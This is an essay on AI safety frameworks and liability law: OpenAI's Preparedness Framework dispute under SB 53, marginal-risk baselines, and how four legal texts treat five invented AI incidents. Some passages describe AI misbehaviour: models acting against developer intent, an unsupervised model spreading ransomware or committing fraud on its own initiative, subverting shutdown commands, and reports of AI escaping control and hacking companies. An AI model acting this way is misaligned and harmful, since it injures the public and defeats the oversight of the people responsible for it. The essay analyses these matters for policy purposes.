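In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the model was the first to reach the High level for cybersecurity. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the model without safeguards that the company's own framework required at that level.

The dispute is about a table in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The row for High cybersecurity capability has one column for risks and another for required safeguards. The risk column covers models that can get around the company's technical controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) for large-scale internal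 deployment, but does not mention autonomy.

The Midas Project reads the safeguards column literally, as requiring the protection for every High model, autonomous or not. OpenAI reads the condition in the risk column as applying to the safeguard too. According to Nolan, OpenAI admitted the wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode replied that the wording didn't seem ambiguous to him.

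The Midas Project has the better reading. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI lists a model's lack of autonomous capability as one argument it can use to show protection against misalignment. OpenAI could therefore have cited lack of autonomy to meet the requirement, which makes it an odd reason for the requirement not to apply. OpenAI's best argument is that the safeguards are meant to address the risks listed beside them, and the sentence about autonomy is the one that most clearly concerns a misaligned model. The requirement also covers large-scale use inside the company, so the public release alone would not prove a violation.

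Even on OpenAI's reading, someone had to judge whether the model was autonomous. OpenAI said it was not, based on indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, but added that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work.

In February, the California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Its November lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach relies on other laws, so it may not settle what it means to follow a framework. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract term against the party that wrote it, but it is unclear whether they would do the same with a safety framework. If they did not, companies would have a strong incentive to write vague frameworks.

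OpenAI now names the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53. It repeats the Preparedness Framework's High cybersecurity threshold almost word for word, as "Tier 2", but commits OpenAI to "appropriate" mitigations instead of specific ones. That change would make a similar complaint harder to bring now. The Preparedness Framework could still matter, because SB 53 also prohibits misleading statements about compliance.

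### Marginal risk

Companies often judge a model by its marginal risk, which is how much it adds to the risk that would exist without it. The result depends on the baseline they choose. For biological weapons, OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021. That baseline is fixed, so a model released in 2026 can't seem safer just because the models of 2025 were already dangerous.

The Preparedness Framework also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would even consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had released a similar one. To relax its safeguards, OpenAI must confirm what the rival did, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic's 2025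 policy had a similar clause, on the grounds that the extra risk "attributable to us would be small".

The main objection is that many small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose the yearly chance of a major biological attack is *r* before any models are available, and each release raises the current chance by a tenth. After *n* releases the chance is

*r* × 1.1^*n*

If *r* is 1 percent, the chance is about 2.6 percent after ten releases and 6.7 percent after 20. Each developer could truthfully say that its model had raised the risk by only a tenth. A rule capping the chance at twice its original level would block the eighth release. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let standards weaken across the industry. OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than its rival does not fully prevent this, because OpenAI's safeguards could still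 fall almost to the level of the least careful company's.

There is also a good case for using marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what is already available. If anyone can download a model that explains how to make a nerve agent, keeping an equally capable model off the market protects almost nobody. It also deprives doctors and security researchers of a useful tool, and may send customers to a company with weaker safeguards. Without some baseline, a developer could be responsible for repeating information found in chemistry textbooks.

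These arguments show that one company may not be to blame for a small increase, so a moving baseline is reasonable for judging blame. They don't show that the total is tolerable, and a moving baseline is a poor guide to that. SB 53 avoids part of the problem, since a developer can't use the law's exclusion for public information just because a rival's chatbot gives the same answer.

### Observed, expected or not ruled out

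A threshold also depends on how much evidence a company needs before treating it as met. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for progress accelerated by AI, which applies if the acceleration is observed or expected. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met this threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

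The same evidence would not have been enough if the policy had required observation. Waiting for observation is especially risky when the danger is rapid progress. One of OpenAI's tests for Critical self-improvement is met when models advance by a generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep doing so for several months. If OpenAI waited four months to be sure, its models would advance as much as they would have in 20 months at the 2024 rate. OpenAI's alternative test, a research agent better than any human scientist, could be met sooner.

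A threshold that depends on what a company "expected" is hard for outsiders to check. A company that privately expected rapid progress could deny it, and nobody could easily prove otherwise. A company might also declare the threshold met too early, perhaps because investors like to hear about rapid progress, but for a safety rule this is usually less harmful than failing to declare it.

OpenAI has added a safeguard while still unsure whether a model had reached a threshold. In August 2026, an unreleased model called Astra did well enough in preliminary tests that OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for cybersecurity. On 7 August, the company began requiring monitoring whenever Astra used tools. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September, 25 days later, that the model had reached that level.

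It is less clear whether OpenAI did everything its framework required at the Critical level. The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Some Astra training continued under stricter security. Continuing was consistent with the framework only if the stricter security counted as the safeguards OpenAI had to specify first. In 2025, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it announced the revision 11 days after deciding that Astra might have reached it.

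### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

SB 53 lets a company change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. A company can therefore legally weaken a threshold. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments before the law took effect without a clear justification.

OpenAI's April 2025 revision loosened its framework. It dropped persuasion, moved nuclear and radiological abilities to a category for further research, and added the clause about rivals' safeguards. Fortune also reported that OpenAI would now release "high risk" models with safeguards, after previously ruling out anything above "medium". That change was smaller than it sounds, because the old framework scored a model's risk after safeguards and the new one scores its abilities before them. The same model could therefore be medium under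 the old framework and High under the new one. The revision also made AI self-improvement its own tracked category.

In 2026 OpenAI mostly tightened its rules. The Frontier Governance Framework added a much lower harm threshold in May. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI required monitoring whenever models at least as capable as its Sol model use tools during reinforcement learning or evaluations. It estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computation it covers. In September OpenAI said that companies should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Developers would then have to argue that a run was safe even if no test had reached a danger threshold.

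## Drafting choices compared on the same five incidents

The Hugging Face breach tested only part of the legal definitions, because nobody was injured and the damage was small. Five invented incidents can test more of them. In each one, we assume the law covers the model and its developer.

- Hospital ransomware: an unsupervised model spreads ransomware, which locks computers until the owner pays, through 30 hospitals. Statisticians later estimate that it caused 70 excess deaths over four months.
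- Mass fraud: an unsupervised model tricks 100,000 people out of $20,000 each, or $2 billion in all.
- Chemical attack: a model gives expert help to an attacker who kills 45 people and seriously injures three.
- Stolen weights: a thief copies a model's weights, and nobody is hurt.
- Grid failure: faulty code written by a model stops a power grid for a day, and share prices fall by $5 billion.

The table applies four texts to the five incidents. For SB 1047, it uses the final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which differs from the June 2024 draft. The American texts treat the size of a harm and the duty to report it separately, so their columns show both. "Harm" means the event is big enough and of the right kind to meet the law's definition of a catastrophe.

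| Incident | SB 1047, final text | RAISE Act, June 2025 | SB 53 | EU serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital ransomware | Harm: probably. Report: probably | Harm: not on deaths alone. Report: probably | Harm: doubtful. Report: doubtful | Yes |
| Mass fraud | Harm: yes. Report: yes | Harm: yes. Report: yes | Harm: doubtful. Report: doubtful | Probably |
| Chemical attack | Harm: doubtful. Report: probably | Harm: no. Report: doubtful | Probably |
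| Stolen weights | Harm: no. Report: probably | Harm: no. Report: no | No, except under the Code of Practice |
| Grid failure | Harm: doubtful. Report: probably not | Harm: no. Report: no | Harm: no. Report: no | Only if somebody is hurt |

None of the five incidents clearly qualifies under SB 53. The original RAISE Act would probably have required four reports, even though its casualty threshold was twice as high. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2025) describes SB 53's definition of risk as the broader of the two, partly because it puts fewer limits on causation. That is fair, but the RAISE Act counted a broader range of losses and required developers to report more before anyone was hurt.

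### Deaths that nobody can name

Suppose the 30 hospitals would normally record 1,150 deaths in four months, and they record 1,220. Nobody can tell which 70 patients would otherwise have lived. The normal total also varies by chance, typically by about 34 (the square root of 1,150), so the true number of extra deaths could plausibly range from fewer than five to more than 130.

Given these figures, there is roughly a 70 percent chance that the attack killed more than 50 people and a 20 percent chance that it killed 100 or more. A court that asks only what is more likely than not would find that the deaths passed SB 53's threshold but not the RAISE Act's. The calculation assumes that the deaths are independent of each other and that the normal total is known exactly, so a bad flu season could easily make it wrong.

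SB 53 also requires a "single incident". If each hospital counts as a separate incident, the average is just over two deaths per incident, far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe. SB 1047 avoided this problem by covering a "series of cyberattacks" on critical infrastructure, but a court would have had to decide whether 70 deaths were "mass casualties".

Who started the attack also matters. If the model attacked the hospitals on its own initiative, the developer had probably lost control of it, and SB 53 would require a report after a single death. If a criminal launched the model and left it running, it is less clear that anyone lost control.

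The EU definition does not require a total count of the harm. Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that the Commission's draft guidance for high-risk systems treats a condition that prolongs a hospital stay as serious harm to health. One patient whose operation was delayed by the attack could therefore be enough to meet the definition, and the developer could report within days instead of waiting four months for the statistics.

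### One fraud or 100,000

The mass fraud meets every part of SB 53's definition except, perhaps, "single incident". The Act lists theft by false pretence, and stolen money is a loss of property. But if each victim counts as a separate incident, the largest loss is $20,000, far below the $1 billion threshold.

The developer could point out that legislators deleted the words about a scheme or course of conduct. The state could reply that one lie to one victim hardly ever yields $1 billion, so "theft by false pretense" would cover almost nothing under the developer's reading, and courts try to avoid readings that make a legislature's words useless. That reply is stronger here than it would be for a series of cyberattacks. The two sides' arguments seem about equally strong.

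The RAISE Act would have covered this case because it had no single-incident rule and counted damage to "rights in money or property", according to the New York State Senate text. SB 1047's final version would also have covered it, because it included any crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence. The bill's June 2024 draft, before two months of amendments, probably would not have, because it included only conduct that would be a serious or violent felony, which in California leaves out most fraud.

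Under the EU definition, one person's loss of $20,000 might already be serious harm to property. This is uncertain because the draft guidance measures damage against an item's purchase price, and a bank balance doesn't have one.

### Three casualties short

The chemical attack has 48 victims and SB 53 requires at least 51, so three more serious injuries would have qualified it. An attack that seriously injured 51 people and killed nobody would also qualify. At the Transportation Department's values for deaths and injuries, that attack would do about $73 million of harm, compared with about $621 million for the chemical attack.

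The developer might still have to report the attack under SB 53 on the broader reading of when a catastrophic risk "materialises", since an attack that killed 45 people could easily have killed more. The RAISE Act required developers to report unauthorised use that gave demonstrable evidence of increased risk, and 45 deaths are strong evidence. The developer's best defence would have been the Act's "probable consequence" test for harm by human attackers.

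The main doubt in Europe is whether the AI caused the harm. One death is enough to make an attack a serious incident, but under the draft guidance the attack doesn't count if the harm would probably have happened without the AI. That may be the case if the attacker was a trained chemist and the AI only saved them a few weeks.

### Stolen weights and a stopped grid

SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act both listed theft of a model's weights as a reportable event if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. A theft would probably qualify if it put a usable copy in the hands of someone who could remove the model's safeguards, but it might not if the copy was encrypted and the thief couldn't open it.

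A developer can't bring the theft under SB 53 by valuing the weights at more than $1 billion. The loss has to come from the model doing something the Act lists, and here the model did nothing. The EU's property clause probably doesn't cover the theft either, because the company can still use its copy. Only the Code of Practice clearly calls for a report.

The grid failure falls outside SB 53 because a bug is not a cyberattack or one of the listed crimes, and the model had not escaped anyone's control. SB 53 also excludes lost share value, and a grid that stops for a day may not be damaged. The June 2025 RAISE Act did not exclude lost share value, so the $5 billion might have counted as damage to rights in property, but the Act still required a weapon or a crime.

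SB 1047 is the hardest case because of its catch-all for harms of comparable severity. Courts often limit such a phrase to things that resemble the examples before it, and SB 1047's examples were all weapons, attacks and crimes. But the bill only required the harm to be comparable in severity, not in kind, so a long blackout in a heatwave might have qualified. Even if it had, the developer would probably not have had to report it, because the separate list of reportable incidents had no catch-all.

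A one-day outage is serious but not irreversible, so it probably doesn't meet the EU's test for critical infrastructure. It would be reportable if somebody died or went to hospital, which is likely in a large city. Researchers attributed about 90 deaths in New York City to the blackout of August 2003. According to Latham & Watkins, the Commission's draft would also leave most incidents involving high-risk systems in such sectors to existing rules, so the grid operator's report might go to a cybersecurity authority instead.

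### Banning AI by its traits

All four texts depend on an event or the risk of one. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that would instead prohibit AI systems based on their capabilities. It has not become law, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

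*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. A system also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by undermining the US government.

The bill also targets "precursor" traits, which are abilities that might lead to superintelligence or to a loss of control. The sponsors' examples are subverting shutdown commands and conducting unauthorised cyberattacks. Their documents differ on the consequences. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* includes systems with these abilities in the ban itself. In the summary, a new federal agency would supervise the removal of the abilities,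 and would supervise destruction only for superintelligence. A company with such a model on the market could face criminal charges with a maximum sentence of 20 years under the first document, but an order to remove the abilities under the second.

Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The sponsors did say that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had acknowledged that their AI had escaped control and hacked other companies.

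The criticism seems right about the wording. Cappelletti described the bill as covering systems that exceed human ability, but the summary uses "match or exceed", which is much broader. The summary also doesn't specify which humans. Current models outperform the average adult at a wide range of mental tasks, but not the best specialist at every one, so the choice of comparison could decide whether a company is breaking the law.

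The cyberattack trait has a different problem, which is that "unauthorised" describes the circumstances of an attack rather than an ability. Companies pay security testers to break into company systems, and a model that can do this with permission can also do it without. The Chemical Weapons Convention handles dual uses with a test of purpose, and American nuclear law defines an atomic weapon partly by the device's principal purpose. The sponsors compare the prison terms they propose to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, but their summary includes no test of purpose.

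Companies can also find ways around a list of traits. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic rifles that had a detachable magazine and at least two listed features, such as a folding stock or a bayonet mount. Manufacturers removed features and went on selling very similar rifles. An AI developer could likewise train a model to pass the agency's shutdown test without making it controllable in other situations.

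The sponsors would probably answer that they intend to cover today's most advanced AI. They want to pause its development until a regulator has written safety rules, and Casar complains that AI is "less regulated than the average food truck". They also say they are holding companies to their own promises, such as Anthropic's 2023 commitment to pause if its models outpaced its safeguards. Some employees of AI companies support them. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was not speaking for the company, told the Associated Press that the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

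If Scholz is right, a threshold of 51 casualties is useless for the worst case, because the law would apply only after people had lost the power to enforce it. This is a good argument for acting on AI abilities before any harm occurs, but it doesn't justify wording this loose in a criminal law, because a developer facing prison needs a test it can apply before building the system. In November, Casar said a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason. Drafters would still have to decide how much help from AI counts as recursive self-improvement, since companies already use AI in their research.

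### Keeping a definition current

Legislators have at least five ways to update a definition or make it flexible, and American constitutional law limits some of them. A law must give people fair notice of what it prohibits, and courts apply this rule against vagueness more strictly to criminal laws than to civil ones. A legislature must also make the basic policy choices itself. Federal courts let Congress delegate the details to an agency if it supplies an "intelligible principle" for the agency to follow, and they nearly always find one. State courts apply their own versions of this rule, some of them stricter.

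Indexing reduces certainty the least, because anyone can look up the current figure. It also raises few legal problems, since a formula leaves officials little discretion. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires companies to notify the government of large mergers. In 2000, Congress set its basic threshold at $50 million and tied later changes to the size of the economy, and by 2025 the figure was $126.4 million. SB 1047 would have adjusted its $500 million damage threshold every year to the nearest $100. That precision serves little purpose when experts might not agree on a loss to the nearest $50 million. Indexing would not change any result in the table. It requires a trusted statistic, and no official index tracks how much computation a dangerous ability requires.

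A catch-all clause reduces certainty the most. The Armed Career Criminal Act lengthens sentences for people with three earlier convictions for violent felonies or serious drug offences. Its definition of a violent felony listed burglary, arson, extortion and crimes involving explosives, then added any crime that "otherwise" posed a serious risk of injury. The Supreme Court tried to interpret that clause in four cases before striking it down as too vague in *Johnson v. United States* in 2015.

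SB 1047's catch-all had a similar structure, and "mass casualties" would have given courts little to measure other harms against. It might well have survived a court challenge anyway, because the Attorney General would have enforced the bill through civil suits. The same words would be far more vulnerable in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which carries prison terms. A drafter who wants a catch-all should at least put numbers in the examples.

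Delegated rulemaking lets an agency change the details without a new statute. Companies lose some certainty, but they usually get notice of a proposed rule and a chance to object. Under the Controlled Substances Act, the Attorney General can temporarily ban a new drug to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety. Violating such a ban can lead to prison, but the Supreme Court upheld the power in *Touby v. United States* in 1991 because Congress had set out what the Attorney General must consider.

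New York has given its AI office a milder power. The New York Legislature's *A. 9449*, which contains the replacement text of the RAISE Act, lets the office write rules to implement the law and consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". The office could hardly use this power to lower the threshold of "more than fifty people" to 20. It might be able to require reports of stolen weights even when nobody has been hurt, which would change the result for one of the clearest failures in the table.

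A developer would have a strong reply, because legislators removed that requirement when they replaced the original Act. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down a state council's smoking rules, partly because the legislature had repeatedly tried and failed to agree on the subject. A rule about what a report must contain would be much safer from this kind of challenge. Arnold and Llerena favour an explicit grant of power over the incident categories, which would avoid most of this argument.

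SB 1047 shows how a legislature can limit such a power. The agency responsible for updating the compute threshold could not have changed the $100 million cost requirement, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) described as "baked into the definition". If the agency had missed its deadline, the old figures would have stayed in force.

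Scheduled review reduces legal certainty only slightly, since the wording stays the same until somebody changes it. Its effect depends on what follows the review. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its limits on common air pollutants every five years and revise them where appropriate. In 2001, the Supreme Court upheld the agency's power to set those limits. The agency has often missed its deadlines, but campaigners can sue to enforce them. California's annual review of its AI terms ends in a recommendation, so it raises no delegation problem but may change nothing.

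An expiry date forces legislators to vote on whether to keep a law, but not to reconsider its terms. Congress wrote the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act to expire at the end of 2005, then extended it four times by 2019 without changing the $5 million certification floor. The law lapsed for 12 days in January 2015 because Congress was late, which left insurers and property owners unsure what cover they had. The 1994 rifle ban expired after ten years, and Congress never renewed it. The Constitution places few limits on expiry dates, and federal prosecutors can generally still charge people for what they did while a temporary law was in force.

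Putting an expiry date on all of SB 53 would be unwise, because even its weak reporting duty would lapse if the legislature deadlocked. Legislators could instead provide that the compute threshold falls from 10^26 to 10^25 operations on a fixed day unless they vote to keep it. Developers would know the new figure years in advance, no agency would need more power, and companies that preferred the old threshold would have to persuade legislators to act.
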